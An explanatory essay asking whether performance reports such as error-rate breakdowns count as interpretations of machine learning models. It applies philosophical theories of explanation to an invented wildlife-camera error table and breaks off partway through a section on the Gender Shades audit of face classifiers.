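# Interpreting a machine learning model and describing its performance: where the difference lies

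## The question and the terms it needs

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples so that it can give answers about new cases. To describe a model's performance is to report how well its answers match the truth, such as what share of photographs it classifies correctly or for which patients its forecasts are wrong. To interpret a model is to explain, in a way a person can understand, what it has learned or how it computes its answers. Researchers and software developers often call both activities "interpretability". Does a description of a model's performance ever count as an interpretation of the model?

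*Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) cites an image classifier that sorted photographs into huskies and wolves by detecting snow, regardless of the animal. Two people might describe this classifier differently. One tests it on photographs whose contents she knows and reports that it is usually wrong about huskies standing in snow. The other reports that it answers "wolf" when there is snow in the picture.

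We can call these the error statement and the snow statement. The error statement follows from the snow statement, since a picture of a husky in snow has snow in it. It is harder to infer the snow statement from the error statement, because a classifier that responded to bright backgrounds, thick winter coats or the absence of grass could also fail on huskies in snow, and the error statement gives no reason to prefer any one of these explanations. Still, the error statement is true and specific, and users can learn something from it about the classifier that an overall score would hide. That may make it a weak sort of interpretation, or it may be something else altogether.

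### Functions, labels and errors

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as any fixed function f that turns an input x into a prediction f(x). Its parameters are numbers set using earlier data. By this definition, Newton's law of gravitation is a model with one parameter, the constant G, and a neural network is a model with millions or billions. Gambhir and colleagues hold that the two differ only in size.

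Supervised learning fits the parameters to training data, which are examples that pair an input x with a label y, the true answer for that input. For the husky classifier, x is a photograph and y is the word "husky" or "wolf". A loss function measures each mismatch between f(x) and y as a number, such as the squared difference (y − f(x))², and training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss small.

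A small training loss alone is little evidence that a model can predict new cases. A look-up table that stores every training example with its label has a training loss of zero but, as Gambhir and colleagues point out, no predictive power for any other case. Practitioners therefore hold back some labelled examples as test data and judge the model on those.

The simplest judgement for a classifier is its accuracy, the share of test cases for which f(x) equals y. Where the answer is a number, each case has a residual, y − f(x): if the temperature was 21 degrees and the model predicted 18, the residual is +3. Statisticians condense the residuals in several ways. The root mean squared error, or RMSE, is the square root of the average squared residual. R-squared, written R², compares the model with somebody who always guesses the average:

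R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared differences between each y and the average y)

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the mean. Many classifiers produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a case counts as positive. The ROC curve plots the share of positives correctly flagged against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under that curve, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

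All of these are performance reports, which state how well a model's outputs match the true answers on some data. An accuracy breakdown is a performance report split by group, condition or type of input. The error statement about huskies in snow is a small accuracy breakdown.

### Who counts a score as an interpretation

Masís (2023), in the practitioner textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning with Python*, places RMSE, R², AUC and ROC curves among the traditional methods of interpretation. Similarly, a function in the InterpretML library takes a model, inputs and true labels, and returns a plot of classification performance as "an explanation object". Masís thinks the traditional methods cover high-level questions, such as whether a model performs well in aggregate, but are very limiting for someone who wants to know why and how it works. The textbook therefore distinguishes scores from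 deeper accounts of a model, but counts both as interpretation.

Murdoch and colleagues base their distinction on the two stages at which mistakes can enter. The first is building the model, which may approximate the relationships in the data badly. Predictive accuracy is how well the model approximates them, and practitioners measure it on test data. The second is interpreting the model, when the chosen method may misrepresent what the model has learned. Descriptive accuracy is the degree to which an interpretation method objectively captures those learned relationships. The two accuracies can differ widely. "It detects snow" describes the husky classifier accurately, but the classifier would do poorly on huskies and wolves photographed in all weathers. Someone could also describe an excellent model falsely. Murdoch and colleagues add a requirement of relevancy, meaning that an interpretation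 must give a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. A doctor diagnosing one patient wants different information from an engineer checking an image classifier for racial discrimination.

The separation between predictive accuracy, a property of models, and descriptive accuracy, a property of interpretations, is less clean than it looks. Murdoch and colleagues define interpretable machine learning broadly, as the extraction of relevant knowledge about relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model". Their catalogue of post hoc methods, which people apply to a model after training, includes the analysis of trends and outliers in predictions, for which they recommend residual plots. They introduce this analysis as a way to help interpret the *performance* of a model. Interpreting a model's performance differs from interpreting the model, but they do not remark on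 the switch.

For Gambhir and colleagues the separation comes first. How good a model is, by error rate or predictive power, is one question. How well people understand it is another, and they divide that into two properties:

- Interpretability concerns structure. Can someone understand, or at least approximate, the inner workings of the model and how it reaches its output?
- Explainability concerns scientific content. Can someone who has interpreted the model connect what they found to existing knowledge of the field?

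A researcher might interpret part of an image network by inspecting the visual patterns it detects, but be unable to match those patterns to any physical quantity. The network would then be partly interpretable but not explainable. The reverse hardly ever happens, in their view, because a person has to identify a feature of a model before relating it to anything.

Gambhir and colleagues also bring in performance, since their post hoc tools include metrics that capture "some notion of the performance of the model on a particular task". They also discuss surrogates, fast networks trained to imitate a slow simulation, and call a surrogate explainable so long as people understand its range of validity and its failure modes in terms of the underlying physics. The requirement to understand failures through the physics seems to matter most, because a bare list of the regions where the surrogate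 fails would not meet it.

Other authors define the terms differently. Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, distinguish three terms. Transparency concerns the method, interpretability concerns the model together with data, and explainability adds human involvement. They say that interpretability always involves data, whereas Gambhir and colleagues call it entirely data-agnostic. The philosophical paper *What is Interpretability?* treats interpretation as something a person does to an explanation to make it more understandable.

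The sharpest clash in terminology is with Broniatowski's *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It uses "explanation" for an account of mechanism, which Gambhir and colleagues would mostly call interpretability, and "interpretation" for what an output means to a person with a decision to make. In one of its examples, a computer scientist reads in a table that a two-class classifier has an accuracy of 52.4%, remembers that a coin flip would get 50%, and concludes that the classifier has essentially no predictive accuracy. This is a good interpretation in Broniatowski's sense, but she has interpreted a score and knows no more than before about how the classifier works.

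The opening question is interesting when "interpretation" means, more narrowly, an account of what a model has learned or how it computes its outputs. The question is then whether a performance report can ever supply such an account. If "interpretation" covers making sense of any number connected with a model, the answer is trivially yes.

### A working test: does the statement need the labels?

A rough way to tell a statement about a model's performance from a description of its function f is to check whether it depends on the true labels y. Computing an accuracy, an RMSE or an AUC requires y, while describing f requires only f and some inputs x. A performance measure is thus a quantity P(f, x, y), and a description of the function is a quantity D(f, x). A statement is about performance if changing the labels, with the model and inputs held fixed, could turn it from true to false.

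Another hypothetical two-class classifier in Broniatowski's table has an accuracy of 26.7%, and Broniatowski observes that flipping the class labels would make this 73.3%. Flipping the true labels nearly triples the accuracy without changing the classifier's internals or its outputs. The statement about snow would still be true after any such relabelling.

One can also discover the snow's influence without the labels. Broniatowski shows a picture of a husky that the classifier took for a wolf, in which LIME, a method for explaining single predictions, picked out the snow. As Gambhir and colleagues describe it, LIME perturbs the input, collects the model's responses to the altered versions, and fits a simple model to those responses, giving more weight to versions close to the original. Somebody has to know that the animal is a husky to call the answer a mistake, but LIME does not use that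 fact.

The test also reduces the disagreement over whether interpretation involves data, because it distinguishes inputs from their correct answers, and "data" can mean either. Interpreting a model may well require realistic inputs, but it does not need the correct answers to them.

This is a working test, though, and not a settled definition. Some respectable methods fall on both sides of it. The best known is permutation importance, which scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual of a Python library for machine learning, presents as a technique for inspecting models. The user computes a score s for the model, such as R², then shuffles the values of one input feature among the cases and computes the score again. After K shuffles, the importance of feature j is the average drop:

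importance of j = s − (1/K) × (sum of the K scores after shuffling j)

In the manual's example, a linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes has an R² of 0.356 on held-out data. Shuffling the body mass index values lowers R² by an average of 0.176 over thirty shuffles, and shuffling blood pressure lowers it by 0.088. Every step of this calculation requires the observed outcomes, y. The figures also seem to show what the model relies on, which sounds like interpretation.

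A little algebra shows what such a figure contains. Take the simplest model, f(x) = wx, with a single input whose average is zero, and score it by mean squared error. The squared error is y² − 2wxy + w²x². Shuffling x leaves the averages of y² and w²x² alone, and brings the average of xy to about zero, because the shuffled inputs no longer have anything to do with the labels. The error therefore rises by

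2w × Cov(x, y)

where Cov(x, y), the covariance, measures how far x and y vary together. The weight w is a fact about the model. The covariance is a fact about the world, or at least about the data. If the labels had no connection with x, the importance would be zero however heavily the model leaned on x. scikit-learn gives a related warning, that a feature of low importance for a bad model could be very important for a good one.

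Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, distinguishes this sort of feature importance from feature effects, which show the relationship between inputs and outputs. For the one-input model, the effect is the slope w, and finding it requires no labels.

The test also has trouble with case-by-case records of errors. In a two-class task, anyone who knows a picture's true label and whether the classifier got it wrong can deduce the classifier's answer. The same is true of numerical predictions, since f(x) is y minus the residual. A full record of errors, with the labels attached, is therefore enough to recover the model's outputs on those cases, and somebody could begin to interpret f from it. Averaging the errors removes most of that information.

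A statement can do without labels and still not be an interpretation. For example, "The classifier outputs 'wolf' for four pictures in ten" needs no labels but explains almost nothing. The label test sorts statements by what they are about. Whether a statement explains anything is a separate question, and philosophers of science have competing theories about it.

### What a user can do with each

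Statements that interpret a model and statements that describe its performance do not determine each other. Molnar notes that there are often several models with similar performance and different interpretations. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film that presents four incompatible versions of one murder. Conversely, the same function can have a different accuracy on every test set. A user who has only one kind of statement is therefore missing information, and what is missing depends on the job.

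A performance report supports predictions about new cases that resemble the test data. scikit-learn's *Inspection* notes that a summary metric assumes that the metric and the test data perfectly reflect the target domain, "which is rarely true". Murdoch and colleagues give the example of a model evaluated on patients from one hospital, whose results may not carry over to others. An interpretation can also support predictions about cases unlike the test data. Given the snow statement, a user can predict that the classifier will not recognise a wolf on a beach, even if no test picture showed one. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of Newton's law, where someone who understands its form knows, without measurements in that regime, to avoid the regime where the distance between two bodies approaches zero.

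The advantage is less clear for repair. The snow statement suggests remedies such as adding wolves on grass to the training data or cutting out the backgrounds. The error statement suggests collecting more huskies in snow, which might work just as well without anyone needing to learn the reason for the errors. Murdoch and colleagues wrote in 2019 that research on using interpretations to correct models had been limited. Gambhir and colleagues advise scientists to decide beforehand what they would do with an interpretation, and to question whether they need one if no decision depends on it.

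Performance reports may be most useful for deciding how much to trust a model. The medical review *Ideal algorithms in healthcare* notes that prediction error sometimes varies substantially between classes of patient, and that a clinician whose patient belongs to a class with high error should give the algorithm's output less weight. To do that, she needs only a breakdown of accuracy by class, which she can have checked by running the model on new labelled cases. Interpretations are harder to check. Murdoch and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure descriptive accuracy, and complained that researchers often rely on hand-picked examples that look reasonable. They favour simulation as a partial remedy. Researchers generate data by a known process, train a model until its predictions are nearly perfect, and see whether the interpretation method recovers the process. Outside such simulations,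 a user may have good reason to trust a table of error rates more than an account of what the model has learned.

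## Philosophical accounts of explanation, applied to a table of errors

A trustworthy table of error rates may explain nothing. Most theorists of explanation agree that claims can be true and well supported yet merely descriptive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a field guide to birds, which can be entirely accurate without explaining why any species looks or behaves as it does. Theorists disagree about what the guide lacks, so they may also disagree about what a table of errors lacks.

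This section applies each account to the same table of errors, taken from an invented case. Suppose a classifier sorts pictures from wildlife cameras into "deer" and "no deer". Each camera has one of two sensors, A or B.

| Pictures | Share of all pictures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Day (all from sensor A) | 75% | 4% |
| Night, sensor A | 12.5% | 4% |
| Night, sensor B | 12.5% | 52% |
| All night pictures | 25% | 28% |
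| All pictures | 100% | 10% |

Splitting the pictures only by time of day shows that the classifier does badly at night, but splitting them by sensor as well shows that it does no worse at night than by day on pictures from sensor A.

A person might want to know why the classifier got this particular picture wrong, why it errs seven times as often at night as by day, or why it outputs "deer" when it does. Only the last question requires an interpretation in the narrow sense. The table might be enough to answer one of these questions and useless for another.

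### Hempel and expectation

The modern debate began with Carl Hempel, who published the deductive-nomological model with Paul Oppenheim in 1948 ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). In this model, an explanation is an argument whose conclusion, the explanandum, describes what is to be explained. The premises, the explanans, must be true, entail the conclusion, and include at least one law of nature that the argument needs. For example, Newton's laws explain where Mars will be next year when combined with the masses of Mars and the sun and their present positions and velocities.

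Hempel needed to separate laws from accidental truths. Even if every member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 were bald, that would not explain why any one of them is. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" does help to explain why a particular sample of gas expanded. The rows of the error table seem more like the generalisation about the school board. They summarise what happened when one classifier was tested on one collection of pictures, and none of them entails that a given picture will be misclassified.

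Some things do follow deductively from the table. The overall error rate is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 28% = 10%, and people who do this sum are apt to say that the night pictures "explain" most of the errors. But the sum works just as well backwards. From the overall rate, the day rate and the shares, one can derive the night rate:

(10% − 0.75 × 4%) / 0.25 = 28%

The overall error rate would be an odd explanation for why the classifier does badly at night. Hempel's critics used a flagpole to make the same objection to his account of explanation. Given the angle of the sun, the laws of optics let us deduce the length of the pole's shadow from its height, or its height from the length of the shadow. Both deductions are valid, but only the first seems to explain anything.

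Hempel's second model, the inductive-statistical model, covers events that laws make only probable. In his example, John Jones recovered quickly from a streptococcus infection because he took penicillin, and almost everyone who takes penicillin recovers quickly. The explanans must make the event highly probable. The probability of an error is 28% for a night picture, which is too low, and 52% for a night picture from sensor B, which is still not high. But a picture from sensor A has a 96% chance of a correct answer. So the table may explain the classifier's correct answers but not its errors.

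### Salmon and relevant differences

High probability was the wrong requirement, according to the American philosopher Wesley Salmon. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, imagines a man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Every man who takes the pills avoids pregnancy, so the argument passes Hempel's tests, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Salmon concluded that an explanation should cite what makes a difference. Within a class A, a property C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if

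P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

Night is relevant to error in this sense, because 28% differs from 10%.

To explain why some member of A has the outcome B, Salmon divides A into cells C₁, C₂ and so on, with each case in exactly one cell. The partition is homogeneous if it meets two conditions:

- P(B | A and Cᵢ) ≠ P(B | A and Cⱼ) for any two different cells
- P(B | A and Cᵢ and D) = P(B | A and Cᵢ) for every cell and every further property D

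The first condition rules out divisions that make no difference, and the second requires every relevant division to be made. The explanation then consists of the overall probability of B, its probability in each cell, and the cell to which the case belongs. It is not an argument, and the probabilities can be arbitrarily low.

Dividing the pictures into day and night fails the second condition, because the night pictures can be split further by sensor, into groups with error rates of 4% and 52%. Dividing them into the first three rows of the table fails the first condition, because two of those rows have the same error rate. Dividing them by sensor alone meets the first condition, and it meets the second if nothing else about the pictures matters. We could then explain an error by saying that the classifier gets 10% of all pictures wrong, 4% of those from sensor A and 52% of those from sensor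 B, and that this picture came from sensor B. So on Salmon's model, a good enough accuracy breakdown does explain an error. The same statement would also explain a correct answer on another picture from sensor B. Salmon accepted this because he thought that if an outcome is really a matter of chance, there is nothing more to know about why it went one way and not the other.

The model also has a way to demote the time of day. Salmon borrows from Hans Reichenbach the notion of screening off. D screens off C from B, within A, if

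P(B | A and C and D) = P(B | A and D) ≠ P(B | A and C)

His example is a barometer. A sudden drop in its reading makes a storm more likely, but once we know that atmospheric pressure has fallen across the region, the reading doesn't change the probability any further. The fall in pressure therefore replaces the barometer reading in the explanation of the storm. In the error table, the error rate at night is 28% overall. For sensor B it is 52% at night, the same as its rate overall, and for sensor A it is 4% at any hour. The sensor therefore screens off the time of day, and darkness drops out of the explanation of the errors just as the barometer reading did for the storm.

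Salmon even offers a measure of how much a partition achieves. Give every picture the error rate of its cell, take the variance of these numbers around the overall rate, and multiply by four so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. For the sensors this comes to

4 × [0.875 × (0.04 − 0.10)² + 0.125 × (0.52 − 0.10)²] ≈ 0.10

and for day and night to about 0.04. Splitting by time of day finds less than half of what splitting by sensor finds.

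However, the classifier is a fixed function, so it always gives the same picture the same answer, which is either right or wrong. Something about the pictures from sensor B must therefore separate those that the classifier gets wrong from the others. This makes the 52% unlike the chance that a uranium atom will decay in the next minute, which was one of Salmon's examples of a class that nobody can usefully divide. A partition that captured the difference between the pictures would have only error rates of 0% and 100%, and Salmon's measure would rise to 4 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.36. The sensor accounts for little more than a quarter of that. The classes in the sensor breakdown are at most what Salmon calls "epistemically homogeneous", meaning that people suspect they divide further but do not know how.

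Salmon does not allow one to finish dividing the pictures by sorting them into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, because the property used to sort them must be knowable without seeing the result. One would have to describe the failures by what is in the pictures instead. Anyone with a complete description of this kind could work out from the labels when the classifier answers "deer", as from any full record of errors. An accuracy breakdown might therefore approach an interpretation if someone kept refining it, but a table with five rows is very far from one.

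In 1971 Salmon hoped that screening off could capture causal relations, but he later gave up this hope. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, different causal arrangements can produce the same statistical relevance relations. If Y causes both X and Z, the relations are the same as if X causes Y and Y causes Z. This problem is acute in the error table, because no sensor B picture was taken by day. Sensor B may cause classifier errors at all hours, or only in the dark. Or the cameras with sensor B may all stand in a foggy valley, and the sensor may not be the cause.

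Salmon's replacement, the causal mechanical model of 1984, explains an event by tracing the physical processes and interactions that led to it. Unlike a shadow, a genuine causal process can carry a mark, as a baseball carries a scuff through the air. But Christopher Hitchcock pointed out that a billiard ball carries both momentum and a smear of chalk, and the model gives no way to identify the momentum as the property that matters to the next collision. By 1997 Salmon held that statistical relevance and causal processes each lack explanatory force without the other. On that view, the table is half an explanation of the errors, and the other half is the process that leads from the lens to the answer.

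### Woodward and the missing cell

In a 2003 book, James Woodward set out an interventionist account of explanation, in which explaining an outcome means showing how it would change if somebody changed the factors it depends on and held the rest fixed. A good explanation answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, and it doesn't need to trace a continuous process.

The table doesn't show what the error rate would be if the cameras with sensor B had sensor A instead. An answer of 4% assumes that the sensor is the cause. To find out, someone would have to mount both sensors on the same posts and photograph the same scenes by day and by night. This would fill in the missing cell for sensor B in daylight and show whether sensor A also fails in the foggy valley. If the errors depended on the sensor and not on the light or the location, the new table would explain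 why the classifier errs more at night. The two tables might still have the same numbers in the rows they share. On Woodward's account, then, whether an accuracy breakdown explains anything depends on how people collected the data, which can't be determined from the percentages.

The experiment could also show how the sensor affects the classifier's answers, whether or not they are correct. An error is a mismatch between f(x) and y, so changing the picture, the classifier or the label can remove it. But an investigator with pairs of photographs of the same scene could ignore the labels and count how often the answer switches from "no deer" to "deer" when the sensor changes. That frequency is a fact about the function, and by Woodward's standard it begins to explain why the classifier answers as it does. It can't be worked out from the error rates alone, because a classifier can have the same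 error rate on two sets of pictures while making opposite mistakes.

### The error rate as something to explain

The philosophers known as the new mechanists think an explanation must do more than show dependence. In an influential statement of the view from 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver held that an explanation describes, without gaps, the entities and activities that regularly bring a phenomenon about. The usual examples come from biology. An explanation of protein synthesis describes ribosomes and messenger RNA, what binds to what, and in which order. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) quotes a passage from this literature according to which an explanation should describe the component parts, their properties and activities, and their organisation in space and time.

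The table doesn't list any part of the classifier. Sensor B is part of the camera, so even the most informative row identifies only something that affects the classifier's input. A mechanist might be satisfied to learn that sensor B adds grain to dark pictures, that units in an early layer of the network respond to grain as they do to fur, and that later layers turn this response into the answer "deer". This account, if true, would explain the 52%, but not vice versa. Philosophers have since written accounts of explanation specifically for this kind of analysis of networks.

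Robert Cummins made a similar but more general argument about psychology in a 2000 essay whose title contrasts the questions "How does it work?" and "What are the laws?". He observed that psychologists have discovered many regularities but rarely call them laws, referring to them instead as effects. In the McGurk effect, for example, people who hear the syllable "ba" while watching a mouth form "ga" often report hearing "da". Calling one listener's report an instance of the McGurk effect does not explain the report. The effect itself needs explaining, and psychologists explain it by working out how the system that has it is organised, for instance by analysing a complicated capacity into simpler ones.

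By the same reasoning, our classifier has a sensor-B effect. We can establish it carefully, replicate it on new pictures and use it to make predictions, and we will then have a better description of what needs explaining. This seems to me the most serious objection to counting an accuracy breakdown as an interpretation, because it applies even to a breakdown with a thousand rows, which would describe a thousand effects that still need explaining.

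Cummins's argument is weaker against a more modest use of the table. Someone who asks why the model got this picture wrong, when it gets most pictures right, learns something from hearing that the picture came from sensor B, much as a patient learns something from hearing that a symptom is a known side effect of a drug. This doesn't tell the patient how the drug works, but she may only have wanted to know where the symptom came from.

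### Answers that depend on the question

Bas van Fraassen (1980) built this observation into a theory. In his account, an explanation is an answer to a why-question and relates a theory, a fact and a context. The context supplies a contrast (why this and not that?) and determines what sort of answer is relevant. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) illustrates the contrast with the question why Adam ate the apple. If the stress is on "Adam", a suitable answer is that nobody else was there, but if it is on "apple", the answer might be that there was also pie but Adam is watching his diet.

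Van Fraassen's account is about the most favourable to performance reports, because under it a report explains whenever the question contrasts two of its rows. A park ranger might ask why the classifier gets the pictures from one camera wrong and not those from its neighbour on the same path. "That one has sensor B" may be all the answer she needs. But a developer who asks why the classifier answered "deer" to a particular picture, and not "no deer", can't find the answer in the table.

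Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that if context alone decides what is relevant, then anything can explain anything. Räz takes the objection seriously and gives context a smaller role. Suppose somebody wants to know which small changes to an input would flip a model's prediction. Her interests determine the question, but the answer has to draw on facts about where the model's predictions change, whatever the context. Likewise, an error rate would not answer the developer's question, even if she were satisfied with it.

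### Accounts written for machine learning

Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argue in *What is Interpretability?* that the older accounts of explanation apply to neural networks without modification, and that computer scientists have been needlessly reinventing them. Their example is a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density and matched expert assessments on 77% of test images. To explain one of its classifications using Hempel's deductive account, they list every weight in the network, the connections between its nodes and the numbers that encode the image. They then add the rule that the network assigns the image to the most probable class, and deduce the output.

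Nobody could take in such an explanation, but they reply that it is still an explanation, because a deduction from laws and facts remains a deduction however long it gets. They call this the indefeasibility of explanation, and they argue that it also holds for Hempel's statistical model, Salmon's causal model and the new mechanists' account. Complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, and understanding depends partly on the person. Interpretation remedies this by turning the explanation into an easier one, perhaps by covering only one patient's image or by approximating the network with a short decision tree.

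A table of errors can be an interpretation in this sense only if it is an explanation, so we have to return to the accounts of Hempel and the others. The way Erasmus and his co-authors treat accuracy hints at the answer. They explain the mammogram network's high accuracy by citing its training procedure and training data, which together are supposed to make accurate outputs probable. Accuracy is the explanandum there, as it would be for Cummins.

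Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, replies that they left out an account on which complexity matters. Kitcher held that science explains by using the same few patterns of argument to derive descriptions of many phenomena. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning they tightly restrict what can fill their blanks. Newton's laws are the model case, since they cover planets, projectiles and tides. The mammogram network has stringent patterns but an enormous number of premises, one for each weight, and it serves a single narrow task. Prasetya concludes that such networks are explainable in some senses of the word but not in Kitcher's.

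The error table starts from few premises, as Kitcher's standard favors, but its two error rates yield conclusions only about how often one classifier goes wrong. The table would meet the standard better if its rows turned out to be instances of something wider, such as a tendency of many image classifiers to mistake sensor noise for texture. A well-known difficulty for Kitcher's account is that Newtonian mechanics lets us derive the planets' present positions from their future ones as economically as the reverse, yet we do not usually think that the future explains the present.

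In *Axe the X in XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence), Páez rejects the whole strategy. He argues that a network's weights are a long list of particular facts about one artefact, whereas Hempel required general laws. Schuster and Boge also doubt that a network instantiates a law. Páez thinks Salmon's causal model does not fit networks either, because numbers passing between nodes interact only by analogy.

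His comment on statistical explanation applies to performance reports. Saying that a network recognised a cat because it has a high probability of recognising cats only restates that the network is reliable. Reliability gives us a reason to expect a correct answer but no information about how the network reached it. This seems right, and it applies equally to unreliability. "It erred because it usually errs on pictures like this" is just as uninformative, unless "like this" picks out something that makes a difference to the outcome.

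Another of Páez's arguments is less convincing. He says that nobody can verify which weights a deep network is using, because a great many settings would give equally accurate predictions. But an engineer who has the network's file can read the weights, even if other settings would have worked equally well. The real difficulty, which Páez also raises, is understanding the weights once we have them.

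Páez proposes aiming for understanding instead. Following Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, he takes understanding a system to be the ability to say what would happen if things were different, and to use that knowledge to repair the system or get what one wants from it. This makes understanding testable. Páez reports an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) in which people who received rule-based explanations became better at identifying which factor had decided a system's advice, but no better at predicting its advice in new situations.

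Someone who has studied our error table would show a similar mixture. She could say where errors will be most common and which cameras to replace first, but she could not predict any individual answer. Páez borrows an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt about a student who knows that carbon dioxide causes global warming but has never heard of the greenhouse effect. A person who knows that sensor B causes errors, even from a proper experiment, is in much the same position.

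Räz focuses more on classifying explanations than on choosing among theories of them. He distinguishes the system in the world S, the dataset D, the learned function F, the model M that computes it, and the optimisation procedure O that trained the model. These distinctions let us classify an interpretation by what does the explaining and what it explains. For example, a heatmap of the pixels that influenced one answer uses M to explain a single output. Investigators who can only feed new data D′ to a model and observe its outputs may still try to understand its behaviour, and this kind of interpretation has the type {D′, F} → F.

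An error table seems to fit that last type, since its makers ran the classifier on new pictures and recorded the results. But Räz compares his types to the domain and target of a mathematical function, which specify the sets the function maps between but not which function it is. A table of file sizes and outputs would also fit the type.

Räz also treats performance as something to explain. Many deep networks generalise, meaning that they achieve high accuracy on test data. This is surprising because they often have so many parameters, compared with the number of training examples, that one would expect them to fit those examples and fail on anything new. Räz wrote in 2024 that there were promising proposals for why they generalise but no satisfactory answer. He suggests that it may also be worth asking why networks do badly in some cases, because this might reveal the kinds of feature that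 help them to generalise. The row for sensor B is an example of such a case.

### Knowing the error rate and knowing the part at fault

Climate scientists have a long record of diagnosing complicated models, and O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, draw on it to distinguish three levels of understanding:

- Instrumental understanding is knowing that a model performed well or badly, for example knowing its error rate on a test.
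- Statistical understanding is being able to give a reason to trust the model by citing relationships between its inputs and outputs, which people find with statistical techniques.
- Component-level understanding is being able to point to a part of the model as the cause of its odd behaviour, or as the crucial reason why it works.

They use "understanding" to mean knowledge that could be the basis for an explanation, and they call instrumental understanding a prerequisite for any explanation of a model's behaviour. So they count knowing a model's error rates as understanding, but at the lowest level.

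The sensor breakdown is harder to categorize. It relates a property of the inputs to whether the outputs are correct, while statistical understanding concerns the outputs themselves, so it looks like a detailed form of instrumental understanding. The investigator would have statistical understanding if she found that the classifier answers "deer" to 70% of the pictures from sensor B and to 25% of pictures of the same scenes from sensor A. She would not need to know which pictures contained deer.

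Two of the cases that O'Loughlin and colleagues discuss show how much an error rate can leave out. In one, Beucler and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate a simulation of atmospheric convection. The network without physical constraints had the lowest error in a climate like the one in its training data. In a climate 4 degrees warmer, it did worse than two networks that respected conservation laws, one through specially designed layers and the other through a penalty during training. Nobody could have predicted this from the error rates in the first climate. O'Loughlin and colleagues credit the special layers with making the success easy to explain, though the network with the penalty also did well in the warmer climate without them.

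The other case started from a pattern of failure. A weather forecasting network became unstable in forecasts of about ten days or more. Its developers eventually suspected one component, a Fourier transform, which treats the map as a flat grid that repeats in both directions and so handles the poles badly. They replaced it with a version designed for a sphere, and the new model was stable for up to a year. The performance report, "It fails after ten days", was useful because it gave the developers a reason to look for a cause. The mismatch between the transform and the shape of the Earth explained the failure, and the successful replacement is the kind of evidence Woodward would ask for.

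This also counts against Páez's claim that causal talk about networks is only an analogy. People can change a component and see what happens to the output, whatever we call the numbers in between. But O'Loughlin and colleagues admit that components do not always have separate functions. The parts of a climate model interact, and some behaviour of the whole may have no single cause.

A follow-up paper, *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science* (O'Loughlin 2026), connects the levels more closely with Woodward's criterion. O'Loughlin argues that component-level understanding matters because it lets scientists answer a wider range of what-if questions, such as whether an instability would persist if they altered a particular module or physical constraint. With only the error table, one can work out what would happen to the error rate if the mix of pictures changed, provided that the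 rate in each row stays the same, but not what would happen if the classifier changed. O'Loughlin thinks that answering what-if questions about components helps scientists earn credibility with decision-makers. His examples show scientists repairing models, which is good evidence that the knowledge is useful but less direct evidence that it persuades anyone.

On none of these accounts does our table tell us why the classifier answers "deer". The accounts disagree about whether it explains the errors.

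| Account | Does the sensor breakdown explain the errors? | What it lacks or depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hempel, deductive-nomological | No | A law that entails the error |
| Hempel, inductive-statistical | Hardly | A high probability; 52% is the best it offers |
| Salmon, statistical relevance | Yes, provisionally | No further relevant split of the pictures |
| Salmon's later view | In part | The causal process from sensor to answer |
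| Woodward | Only with experimental support | Evidence from swapping the sensors |
| New mechanists | No | The classifier's parts and what they do |
| Cummins | No | An analysis of how the classifier works |
| Van Fraassen | Sometimes | A question that contrasts the two sensors |
| *What is Interpretability?* | Undecided | Which older account of explanation one applies |
| Kitcher, as Prasetya applies him | No | A wide range of phenomena from few patterns |
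| Páez | It gives some practical understanding | The ability to predict the classifier's answers |
| Räz | It fits a type of explanation | An actual explanation of that type |
| O'Loughlin and colleagues | It gives instrumental understanding | Input–output relationships, then components |

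## Accuracy by group: face classifiers that misjudged darker-skinned women

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited three commercial products that classify the face in a photograph as "male" or "female". Its accuracy breakdown is perhaps the best known in machine learning, and it has much the same form as the table for the wildlife cameras.

About 80% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, had lighter skin, and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. A product that misclassified all of those women and no one else would still have scored 95.6%. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where women hold a large share of the seats. A dermatologist assigned each person a type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest skin) to VI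 (darkest). Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The gender labels were binary, like the products' answers, and were based on each member's name, title and appearance.

The two researchers tested the products in April and May 2017, with these error rates:

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
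| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

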